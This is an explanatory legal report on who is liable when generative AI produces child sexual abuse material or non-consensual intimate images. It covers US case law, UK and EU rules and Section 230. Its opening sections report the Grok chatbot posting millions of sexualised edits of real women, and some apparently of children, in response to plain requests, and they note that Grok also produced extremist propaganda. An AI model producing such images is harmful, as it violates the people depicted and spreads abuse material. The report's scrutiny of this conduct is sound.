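# Liability and reporting duties when generative AI models produce illegal material

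## The parties and the kinds of illegal material

Generative AI models produce pictures, video, text and sound on request, and some of that output is illegal to make, hold or share. The most serious kind is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images, video or other material showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child. Non-consensual intimate images (NCII) are nearly as serious. These are sexual images of a real person, photographed or generated, that are made or shared without that person's consent. Lawmakers wrote most of the older rules for photographs, and police looked for the people who took them and the people who passed them on. A generated image involves more parties, including companies that never saw it, and courts and regulators are still deciding how to divide responsibility among them.

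### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, a social network in the same group. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok. A user could reply to another person's post and ask the Grok account to alter the photograph in it, and the account would post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, describe users flooding the account with requests to undress real women and children or to put them in swimwear and sexual poses. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million.

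X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

The most quoted estimate for the episode, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online harm, is about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of them appearing to show children. The centre drew a random sample of 20,000 from roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X, and classified the sample with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the resulting table, which lists 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of them showing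 likely children. Scaled up to all the images, those counts become 3,002,712 and 23,338, though the sample is too small to support that much precision. Because the second figure rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for any mistakes by the AI tool.

In this estimate, "sexualised" includes a person in underwear or swimwear, according to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The researchers did not examine the users' instructions or the original photographs. They therefore could not tell whether a picture was an edited photograph or entirely invented, or whether the people shown had consented, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains. The centre also described the children inconsistently. Its table uses "likely children", SpaceDaily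 quotes it as counting images that "appear to depict children", and The Independent quotes "clearly under the age of 18".

None of those phrases means CSAM, and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing any. Some of the 23,000 images may well meet a legal definition, but the centre did not count how many. Later writers have dropped this qualification. The National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of the US states, wrote in August 2026 that the 23,000 images were CSAM, and Vergnolle (2026) did the same in December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for child sexual abuse imagery, was more cautious at the time. It had found clearly illegal images on the dark web that were allegedly made by Grok, but had not classed anything from the Grok account on X as clearly illegal,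 according to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Two other counts support the general scale. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 Grok images from the week to 1 January and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire. It also found that 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger, a higher share than the other centre's 0.5 percent because it counted them whatever they were wearing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) also provides the best evidence on consent, finding that 95 percent of the messages addressed to Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

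### One image, seven parties

On X, a single corporate group ran nearly every step. More often, unrelated parties carry out the steps, and each knows something different. Suppose a fake nude image of a real woman, made from a holiday photograph, turns up in a group chat.

It began with a developer, the company that trained a general-purpose image model. The developer chose the training data. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites audits that found pornography, NCII or known CSAM in widely used public image collections. The developer also chose how to release the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers receives every request and every output, so it can refuse requests, keep records and report. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that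 let anyone run a copy, does not receive the requests or outputs of those copies. It knows that some people will misuse them, but it will probably never learn of this woman's case.

Next, someone fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen pictures. That person may be anonymous and have no money, but knows what the adapted model is for. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports models fine-tuned to reproduce the likeness of identified abuse victims, and notes that the files are easy to share and can run offline.

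The adapter then uploaded the file to a model host, a site that stores and distributes model files made by others. A host can read the file's name and description, look at any sample pictures, and remove the listing. It cannot see what people make with the file after they download it, or delete their copies. Ding and colleagues put the number of "deepfake" variants on hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai at almost 35,000, most of them sexual. When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, journalists found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

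An app operator put a simple interface on top of the model to make a nudify app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. The operator would struggle to plead ignorance, having designed the service for that purpose, advertised it and taken payment. It also depends on ordinary suppliers. In one audit of 85 nudify websites that Ding and colleagues cite, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. These suppliers have power over the sites. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after one of its service providers withdrew. The apps rarely disclose which model they run, so a lawyer who starts from the finished picture may never be able to trace it to the model's developer.

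The user knows the most about the woman in the photograph, including who she is and that she did not consent. They picked the photograph, gave the instruction and posted the result. American legislators have mostly targeted users. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that the vast majority target individuals who create, solicit or share the images, while five explicitly target technology companies.

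The social network that carries the group chat is a content host, a service that holds material its users upload. It receives the picture with no reliable record of how it was made or whether the woman agreed. It can compare the picture with lists of known illegal files, run software that guesses at the content, or act when she complains, and it controls how widely the picture can spread. If the chat is encrypted end to end, the network may not see the picture. The last party, the recipient, may take it for a real photograph and only has to choose whether to delete it, report it or pass it on.

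Most of these gaps in knowledge did not exist with Grok, because the same group trained the model, ran the chatbot and owned the network where the chatbot published. It received each request and could have refused before any image existed. AI Forensics bases much of its case for holding the company responsible on this and on its finding that users got the images with plain requests, without trickery. xAI's terms, however, stated that users "own and are responsible for" what they generate. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that after Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, the company said people who tried to make sexual content involving minors had deliberately broken those terms and worked to get round its safeguards. The company was defending Grok Imagine, its separate tool for images and video, while AI Forensics had mainly measured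 what the Grok account published on X, much of it images of people in swimwear or underwear. Both accounts could be accurate, but the company's would then leave most of the episode unexplained.

### Three kinds of image

If the woman in the example had been sixteen, the image could have been CSAM, and reports of it would have gone to a hotline. In the United States, the hotline is the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports from the public and online services and passes them to the police. Other countries have their own hotlines, such as Point de Contact in France and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, whose analysts have legal permission to view and assess suspected material.

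Analysts and investigators at these bodies have to work out where an image came from to know whether there is a victim to find. A wholly synthetic image shows no real, identifiable child or adult, so nobody in it can complain or sue. Police who mistake it for a photograph may search for a child who does not exist. The model that made it may still have learned from photographs of real children being abused. The National Association of Attorneys General explains that American prosecutors charge wholly synthetic material under federal obscenity law and use the child pornography statutes where a real child is identifiable.

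An altered image is made from a picture of a real, identifiable person, as when someone feeds a school photograph to a nudify app. The abuse it shows never took place, but classmates, employers or strangers may recognise the person. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the centre identified more than 275 direct victims of generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Offenders also use such pictures for blackmail. Some make one after a child refuses to send a real picture, then threaten to spread it unless the child sends more.

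The third kind is new images of known abuse victims. Offenders use a model to produce further scenes from existing photographs of abuse, sometimes many years later, when the victim is an adult. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that its experts can often recognise such an image as generated only because they know the child and that the event never happened. Lists of known illegal files are little help in detecting these images, since a new scene matches no earlier photograph.

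A recipient usually cannot tell a deepfake of a real person from a synthetic image by looking, and neither could the researchers who counted Grok's output. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) notes that that output included both. The total of three million therefore does not show how many victims there were.

Sexual images are the most heavily regulated illegal output, but other kinds also raise the question of who is liable. A chatbot may falsely accuse a named person of a crime, which can be defamation. A fraudster may generate an advertisement in which a celebrity appears to recommend a fake investment. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that Grok also produced Nazi and Islamic State propaganda. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson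 considers a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to recruit. A claimant would struggle to prove that the developer knew of that particular use, and the developer could argue that the group's tampering with the model broke the link between the developer's conduct and the harm. The same argument applies equally to an image model that a user has adapted.

### Liability, and protection from it

Liability means different things in criminal and civil cases. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes a person or company, must prove guilt to the highest standard, and can ask for prison or a fine. It must usually also prove the defendant's state of mind, for example that a person knowingly possessed an image, which is easier to prove against the user or the adapter than against a developer who never saw the file. In a civil case, someone sues for compensation or for an order to stop, and the standard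 of proof is lower. The claimant may be the person in the picture, but a government can also sue, as Oregon and Virginia did against Musk's companies.

Regulatory liability depends less on any single image than criminal or civil liability does. A regulator enforces duties about how a company runs its service, such as assessing risks or removing material on time, and can penalise a company that neglected them. In January 2026, Britain's Ofcom opened such an inquiry into whether X had identified and reduced the risk of illegal content on its platform, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). Criminal, civil and regulatory proceedings can run side by side. The Grok episode has led to a French criminal investigation, American civil suits and the British inquiry.

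A company that faces any of them may first invoke intermediary protection, which shields a service from liability for material supplied by someone else. Legislators adopted these rules because a network that carries millions of posts a day cannot vet each one. If it were liable for every post, as a publisher is, it would have reason to delete anything doubtful or stop accepting posts from the public. The main American version is Section 230, a 1996 statute. Its exceptions include federal criminal law, so it does not block a federal prosecution over CSAM. In the European Union, a host keeps its protection only if it removes illegal material promptly after being notified of it.

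Both versions assume that the material came from someone else. That assumption fits a social network that stores a finished picture, but it fits a chatbot badly, because the user supplies a sentence and perhaps a photograph and the company's model generates the rest.

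## Deciding whether a generated image is illegal

In the United States, whether a generated picture of a child is illegal depends on what it shows and whether a real child is in it. Federal child pornography law covers "sexually explicit conduct", which means real or simulated sexual acts and the lascivious display of the genital area, so most of Grok's pictures of children in swimwear probably fall outside it. Explicit pictures of children who do not exist are harder to classify, and most of the recent litigation is about them.

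### Two federal routes

Prosecutors can choose between two statutes. Section 2252A of the federal criminal code forbids people to distribute, receive or possess "child pornography", and section 2256(8) defines that term in three clauses:

- Clause A covers an image whose production involved a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, which is the ordinary photograph of abuse.
- Clause B covers a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is "indistinguishable" from, that of a minor engaged in such conduct.
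- Clause C covers an image that someone has created, adapted or modified so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in such conduct.

Clause C covers altered images. The Justice Department describes a Tampa man who put a real girl's face into thousands of pornographic pictures and videos and shared them online. A federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The definition of an identifiable minor also includes a person whose childhood picture was used to make the image, so the clause protects abuse victims who have since grown up.

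Clause B, read on its own, covers a realistic picture of an invented child. An image meets it if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor, and drawings and cartoons do not count. But section 2252A lets the defendant escape liability under clause B, though not clause C, by proving that no actual minor was used in producing the image. That will often be true of generated images, but the wording leaves room for dispute. If a model was trained on photographs of abused children, a prosecutor could argue that its output did involve actual minors. The National Association of Attorneys General also treats as open whether a generated child might depict a real one, since models train on existing pictures.

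Section 1466A, which Congress added in 2003, avoids the difficulty by treating the image as obscenity. It applies to any visual depiction, including a drawing or cartoon, that shows a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. Prosecutors need not show that the minor exists. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a jury can find the image obscene only if the average person, judging by community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. An alternative clause drops most of that test for certain graphic depictions, but in *United States v. Handley* (2008) a federal court in Iowa held that clause unconstitutionally broad.

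Making, distributing or receiving an image that breaks section 1466A carries the same penalty as distributing child pornography, five to twenty years in prison for a first offence. These cases now make up a large share of the remaining federal obscenity prosecutions. *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) reviewed prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal cases against producers of adult pornography had almost disappeared, and that prosecutors used the obscenity statutes mainly alongside child pornography charges.

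### Why a real child makes the difference

Congress needed two routes because of how the Supreme Court has interpreted the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The appeals court opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) traces the reasoning through four cases.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so a state may ban its sale, but the Court held that this power does not extend to private possession in the home. It rejected Georgia's argument that the state could ban possession to protect the man's mind from the films. In a footnote, the Court allowed that compelling reasons might justify a ban on possessing some other kinds of material.

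In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states may ban sexual material made with real children even if it is not obscene. Its main reason was the harm to the children, since the material is a lasting record of their abuse, circulating it makes the harm worse, and selling it gives people a reason to make more. The justices also thought such material had slight value at best.

Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court applied this reasoning to a man who kept four photographs of adolescents at home. It rejected his argument based on *Stanley*, saying that Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures by shrinking the market, not to control his thoughts. The Court added that abusers use such pictures to persuade other children to take part.

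In 1996, Congress extended the definition of child pornography to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor. The Court struck down that wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). *Ferber* and *Osborne* both depended on harm to the children who were filmed, and a wholly synthetic image involves no such children. The government could not rely on obscenity either, because the 1996 act did not require the images to be obscene.

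The government offered other reasons for the ban, and the Court rejected each one. The government argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, and the justices replied that a government cannot ban speech fit for adults because a child might see it. It also claimed that the images encourage offenders, but the justices found that it had shown only a remote link to any actual abuse. Its third argument was that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer picture would serve as well. Finally, the government said that prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from virtual ones, and the justices held that a government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

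The Court did not rule on altered images of real children, but remarked that they resemble the *Ferber* material more than wholly virtual images do, because they affect actual children. According to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature, courts have consistently read federal law as prohibiting sexually explicit images of identifiable minors, even altered ones.

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which created section 1466A and replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable". The Senate's report on the bill predicted that wholly virtual images would remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future, as quoted by Hall and Carpenter (2026) in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a defence filing in a later case. The senators therefore expected that defendants could rarely claim truthfully that no real child was involved. Free image models have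 since made that claim true in many cases.

### United States v. Anderegg

The case against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, began in October 2023, when Meta reported to the CyberTipline that an Instagram user had sent a direct message containing what looked like generated CSAM to a minor's account. The user told the minor that he had made the images with Stable Diffusion, a model that people can download and run on their own computers. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices. The Independent reported that the devices held more than 13,000 generated images, many of them allegedly CSAM. The government concedes that no real child appears in the images on which it bases the charges.

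Prosecutors brought four charges under section 1466A, for producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under sixteen, and possessing at least one. In February 2025 a district judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously upheld the dismissal. The allegations had not gone to trial, and the judges assumed they were true only to decide whether the charge could proceed.

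The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by pointing to the link to interstate commerce that the possession charge requires. Prosecutors said that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the model from the internet. Judge Lee, writing for the court, replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government had also conceded at oral argument that it would rely only on possession in the home for this charge. Prosecutors then argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. The judges found no such limit, since the 1969 decision depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

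The remaining question was whether obscene virtual CSAM should be treated like real CSAM, which *Osborne* allows a state to ban people from possessing even at home. The government argued that the images could be used to groom children and could make abuse seem normal, and that they kept up demand for real material and made real offenders harder to convict. Lee found that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002. The justices had left room for a ban if the government could show a much stronger link between virtual images and abuse, but prosecutors had mostly repeated the old arguments. Lee admitted to "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 decision to present technology, but wrote that a lower court had to follow it.

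Lee also wrote a separate opinion, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for further guidance if a suitable case arises. Lee noted that Justices O'Connor and Thomas had foreseen in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that an image is real. Lee also raised an argument the government had not made, that because image models have trained on datasets containing CSAM, people who want generated images may create demand for real ones, and the reasoning of *Osborne* might then apply after all. Lee thought the evidence in this case was too thin to decide the point.

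Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor, and each carries a longer minimum sentence than possession would have. The ruling therefore gives limited protection, because anyone who has such an image at home has either made it or received it, and section 1466A punishes both. The production charge is the weak point for prosecutors. The district judge refused to extend *Stanley* to making images at home, and the appeals court was not asked to decide that question. Anderegg could raise it on appeal if a jury convicts him, and a win would put much more conduct beyond the reach of federal law.

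No report of a rehearing or a petition to the Supreme Court had appeared by early December 2026. The usual deadline for a petition was 23 November, though a justice can extend it. In November, Calvert (2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the decision shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual CSAM.

### Yener and Seaton

*United States v. Yener*, decided by a federal court in Florida in January 2026, shows how narrow the protection is. The defendant was charged under section 1466A with possessing generated images and also faced separate terrorism-related charges. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the judge accepted the reasoning of the district court in *Anderegg* and rejected the same commerce argument. The defendant lost because investigators had found the images outside his home, on a phone he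 was carrying at a diner and in a storage unit. The judge held that *Stanley* protects the home and declined to treat a phone as an extension of it. On that view, a person who takes the same file out of the house loses the protection, which is an odd result when most people keep their private files on a phone.

Eddie Seaton, a police officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, had three cartoon images on his home computer that appeared to show boys in sexual conduct with a woman. Prosecutors charged him with *receiving* them, so *Stanley* did not help him. A jury convicted him of receiving the cartoons and of possessing about 300 images of real CSAM, which examiners had found among the deleted files on his hard drive. He received 84 months in prison for both offences. His lawyers argued that a cartoon harms nobody and that the 2002 decision protects it. In October 2025 the Eighth Circuit held that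 the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". The judges pointed out that the law struck down in 2002, unlike this one, had not required obscenity.

Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to take Seaton's case in March 2026. They argued that the obscenity requirement gives defendants little protection because almost any jury will find a sexual picture of a child offensive. In *Waiver*, Solicitor General Sauer (2026) declined to respond for the government unless the Court asked him to. Even if the justices had taken the case, it would have been poorly suited to settling the question Lee raised, because nobody could mistake Seaton's cartoons for photographs.

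Defendants who plead guilty do not usually test these limits. In an Alabama case reported by the Justice Department, a registered sex offender on probation pleaded guilty to possessing obscene images after a search of his phone found both real and computer-generated material. He received a 20-year sentence.

### State tests and bills in Congress

At least thirty states had amended their laws to cover generated CSAM by July 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Most of these laws consider both how the image was made and how it looks, but their tests for appearance differ. In Alabama, the image must be "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor, meaning that a reasonable person would conclude that it shows an actual individual under 18. California's law covers generated data depicting "what appears to be a person under 18 years of age". North Carolina's test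 is whether a reasonable person would believe that the image depicts an identifiable individual.

The Alabama and North Carolina tests differ in the wording the association quotes, although it regards them as much the same. A lifelike picture of an invented child would meet Alabama's test, because it looks like an actual person, but would fail North Carolina's unless a viewer took it for somebody in particular. California's wording is the broadest of the three and close to the "appears to be" language that the Supreme Court struck down, so its validity depends on an additional requirement of obscenity. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* explained that the bill included this requirement when Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced it in 2024, but objected that this did not cure the ban on possession, because *Stanley*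 protects the possession of obscene material too. The Seventh Circuit's ruling supports that objection for possession at home, though it does not bind courts in California.

The ENFORCE Act would keep the current definition of an illegal image but treat section 1466A offences more severely. The same rules would apply to them as to child pornography offences on sex offender registration, pretrial detention and supervised release, and there would be no time limit for prosecution. The bill would also widen the interstate commerce element of the production offence in section 2252A. The Senate passed it in December 2025, but the House had not yet done so by August 2026. The bill would not revive the charge that Anderegg defeated, because Congress cannot cure a constitutional defect by raising the penalties.

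The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, which had not left committee by July 2026, would go further and abolish the defence that no actual minor was involved. Clause B would then ban realistic synthetic images whether or not they are obscene, much like the ban the Court struck down in 2002. The bill's sponsor seems to have expected a court challenge, since the bill provides that the rest should stay in force if a court strikes down any part.

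### Britain and the European Union

English law has no equivalent of *Stanley* and does not require an image to show a real child. In 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 from photographs to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If the dominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the person as one. Making or sharing such an image is a crime under the 1978 act, and possessing one, even at home, is a crime under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The image only has to be "indecent", which a jury decides by ordinary standards of propriety, so some images that fall short of the American definition are illegal in England. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 separately makes it a crime to possess drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images of children that are pornographic and either grossly offensive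 or obscene.

The European Union's 2011 directive sets a minimum that national criminal laws must meet. Its definition of child pornography includes "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and images of anyone who appears to be a child engaged in such conduct. Member states must punish production, distribution and possession. But they may choose not to punish someone who makes a realistic image and keeps it only for private use, provided that no real abuse material was used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading. This exception describes a case much like Anderegg's home collection, and its condition about source material is close to the training-data point in Lee's separate opinion. A defendant who used a model trained partly on abuse images might not meet that condition. The European Commission proposed a revised directive in 2024.

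### Whether keeping an image at home should be a crime

The main argument for having the Supreme Court revisit its 2002 decision is that generated images are hard to tell from photographs. This leads to wasted searches, and it lets offenders with real abuse images claim that a model made them, or edit them to look generated. Existing law deals with part of this problem, because under clause B the prosecution only has to show that an image looks real, and the defendant must then prove that it involved no actual minor. However, in 2002 the Court saw serious constitutional difficulty in making defendants prove that their speech is lawful, and it has never fully tested the 2003 version of the defence.

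A ban on possession would also cover people even if the police cannot show that they made or shared anything. This would help prosecutors, but only modestly while production and receipt remain crimes. Civil libertarians object to this wider reach. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns against solving online exploitation at the expense of other liberties, and cites the law in the 2002 case as one broad enough to censor protected speech. The objection is stronger for obscenity, because a person cannot know for certain whether an image is obscene until a jury decides.

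Evidence that private viewing leads to abuse would change the argument, but the judges in *Anderegg* found the research inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside that offence. That figure describes people whom police caught with illegal material, mostly real images, and cannot show that the material caused the conduct. The commission's 2012 report concluded that most research did not find that viewing such material causes people without other risk factors to commit sexual offences.

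The argument about training data is newer and more promising, since the justices in 2002 had no reason to consider it. The child-protection group PACT makes it in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, stressing that models learn from existing images. But the argument fits some defendants much better than others. Someone who trains a model on abuse photographs uses real victims and adds to the demand for such material. A person who downloads a general-purpose model may have no idea what was in its training data, and downloading it requires no new photographs. A ban resting on this argument would need to distinguish between them, as the European private-use exemption tries to do.

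### Altered images of adults

Whether a fake nude of an adult is illegal depends mainly on consent and on what someone does with the picture. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of May 2025, makes it a crime to share, or threaten to share, intimate images of real people without their consent, including generated ones, but not to make or keep them. The act also covers images of children, so it can apply to a fake nude of a schoolgirl that does not show "sexually explicit conduct" as federal child pornography law defines it. In England, sharing an intimate image without consent is an offence, and a 2025 act made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to. A European directive of 2024 requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, making such images and then releasing them to the public where serious harm is likely.

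The table sets out the position for each kind of image. The American column gives federal law only, and many states go further.

| Kind of image | Act | United States (federal) | England and Wales | EU minimum rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic image of an invented child | Making | Crime if obscene | Crime | Crime, but states may exempt private use |
| | Sharing | Crime if obscene | Crime | Crime |
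| | Keeping at home | Protected in *Anderegg*, which binds courts in three states | Crime | Crime, but states may exempt the maker's private use |
| Sexually explicit altered image of a real child | Making | Crime if meant for distribution, otherwise punishable as possession | Crime | Crime; reach of the private-use exemption unclear |
| | Sharing | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| | Keeping at home | Crime | Crime | Crime; reach of the private-use exemption unclear |
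| Drawing or cartoon of an invented child | Making | Crime if obscene | No separate offence, but the maker may be guilty of possession | Left to national law unless realistic |
| | Sharing | Crime if obscene; receiving is also a crime, as in *Seaton* | Crime if obscene | Left to national law unless realistic |
| | Keeping at home | Protected on the reasoning of *Stanley* | Crime if pornographic and grossly offensive or obscene | Left to national law unless realistic |
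| Fake intimate image of a real adult, without consent | Making | No federal crime | Crime | No duty to punish making alone |
| | Sharing | Crime | Crime | Crime if public and likely to cause serious harm |
| | Keeping at home | No federal crime | No general offence | No duty to punish |

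## Deciding whether the law on intermediaries protects the company

A person harmed by an illegal image that a model produced may want to sue the company that runs the model. In the United States the company can raise Section 230 as a defence, and if the judge accepts it, the claim fails however careless the company was. The European Union's equivalent is the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online services. Neither Section 230 nor the Digital Services Act mentions generative AI.

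### The Section 230 test

The central sentence of Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, an essay from 2023, the lawyer Jess Miers sets out the three-part test that courts take from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*. A defendant has protection if

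- it is an "interactive computer service",
- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content, and
- it did not create the content.

Any service that gives several users access to a server is an interactive computer service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress. A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers easily qualifies. A developer that publishes a model's weights has a weaker case, because people who run the model at home don't connect to the developer's servers.

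Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends partly on how the claimant frames it. A defamation suit does, because the wrong is publishing the falsehood. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that courts have sometimes allowed claims about a product's design or a company's duty of care, even where other people's content contributed to the harm. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a discrimination claim proceed because Facebook's advertising algorithm had itself allegedly discriminated. A woman shown in a fake nude could similarly sue over the release of an image editor without basic safeguards, though a judge might still regard that as a publishing claim.

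The argument about AI is mostly over who created the content. Under the statute, a creator is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing it. One picture can therefore have several creators, and a company does not keep its protection merely by showing that the user was one of them.

### Material contribution

Almost every service changes the material it carries in some way, if only the typeface, so courts needed a test for when a service has become a co-creator. Many ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

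Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It made subscribers choose from set answers about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used those answers to decide which listings each person could see. It also gave them an empty box for additional comments. Fair housing groups sued over discrimination. The court held that Section 230 protected the site for whatever people typed into the box, even if they stated a discriminatory preference, because the site had neither requested nor encouraged such statements. The judges called features like the box "neutral tools". Section 230 did not protect the site for the questions and filtered searches, because it had built the alleged discrimination into them.

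Two later decisions fall at opposite ends of the range. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google search for his name produced a snippet wrongly linking him to a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had cut and reformatted text from another site, and a federal appeals court held that this did not contribute to the alleged defamation. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, a website paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records and then sold them. The court refused protection because publishing those records was the unlawful act, and the site had commissioned it.

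To apply the test to a model, a court has to separate what the user supplied from what the model added. The falsehood comes from the user when a chatbot polishes a false accusation that the user wrote, and from the model when the chatbot answers an innocent question by inventing a criminal record for a real person. A fake nude falls between these cases because the user chooses the victim and knows that she has not consented, while the model supplies the nudity. The picture is unlawful only when those elements are combined, so a court could reasonably find that the company contributed materially. When a model generates a wholly synthetic image of child abuse, the user contributes only the request.

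The Congressional Research Service expects legal protection to vary between products. It cites scholars who place products on a range from search engines that retrieve text to "creative" engines that compose it. Image generators belong near the creative end because they rarely return a picture that somebody else made.

### Rulings on advertising tools and moderation

The closest rulings so far concern Facebook advertisements. *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) arose from scam advertisements that used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. A federal judge in northern California accepted that Meta, Facebook's owner, might have contributed to the fraud by optimising the advertisements' appearance so that more people would respond. That was enough to prevent Section 230 from ending the case at an early stage, although Meta had not started the scam.

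*Bouck v. Meta*, which the same court decided in March 2026, is closer to generative AI. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings at the inflated price. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images to accompany an advertiser's message. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the Section 230 defence. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta". A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests a broad reading of the ruling, in which Section 230 covers text that a model copies from its user or its sources but not new text it writes.

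On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs said that Facebook's algorithm had spread the scammers' advertisements, not that Meta's software had helped to write them. Seeborg held that the algorithm was a neutral tool and that Section 230 barred the claim. The two rulings are useful for deciding cases about images because the judge, the court and the type of fraud were the same, and the alleged generation of content accounted for the different result.

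*Bouck* has limited authority. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that Seeborg was deciding a motion to dismiss, so he assumed the allegations were true and made no findings about what Meta's tool did. His ruling does not bind other courts. In June 2026 he dismissed the case after all, because a federal statute bars certain class actions that allege false statements about securities under state law. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made some of the false statements, and that argument made the securities statute apply. Another judge of the same court followed him in two related cases in July. The securities statute would not bar a suit over a fake nude, but the dismissal makes it less likely that an appeals court will review Seeborg's reasoning on Section 230.

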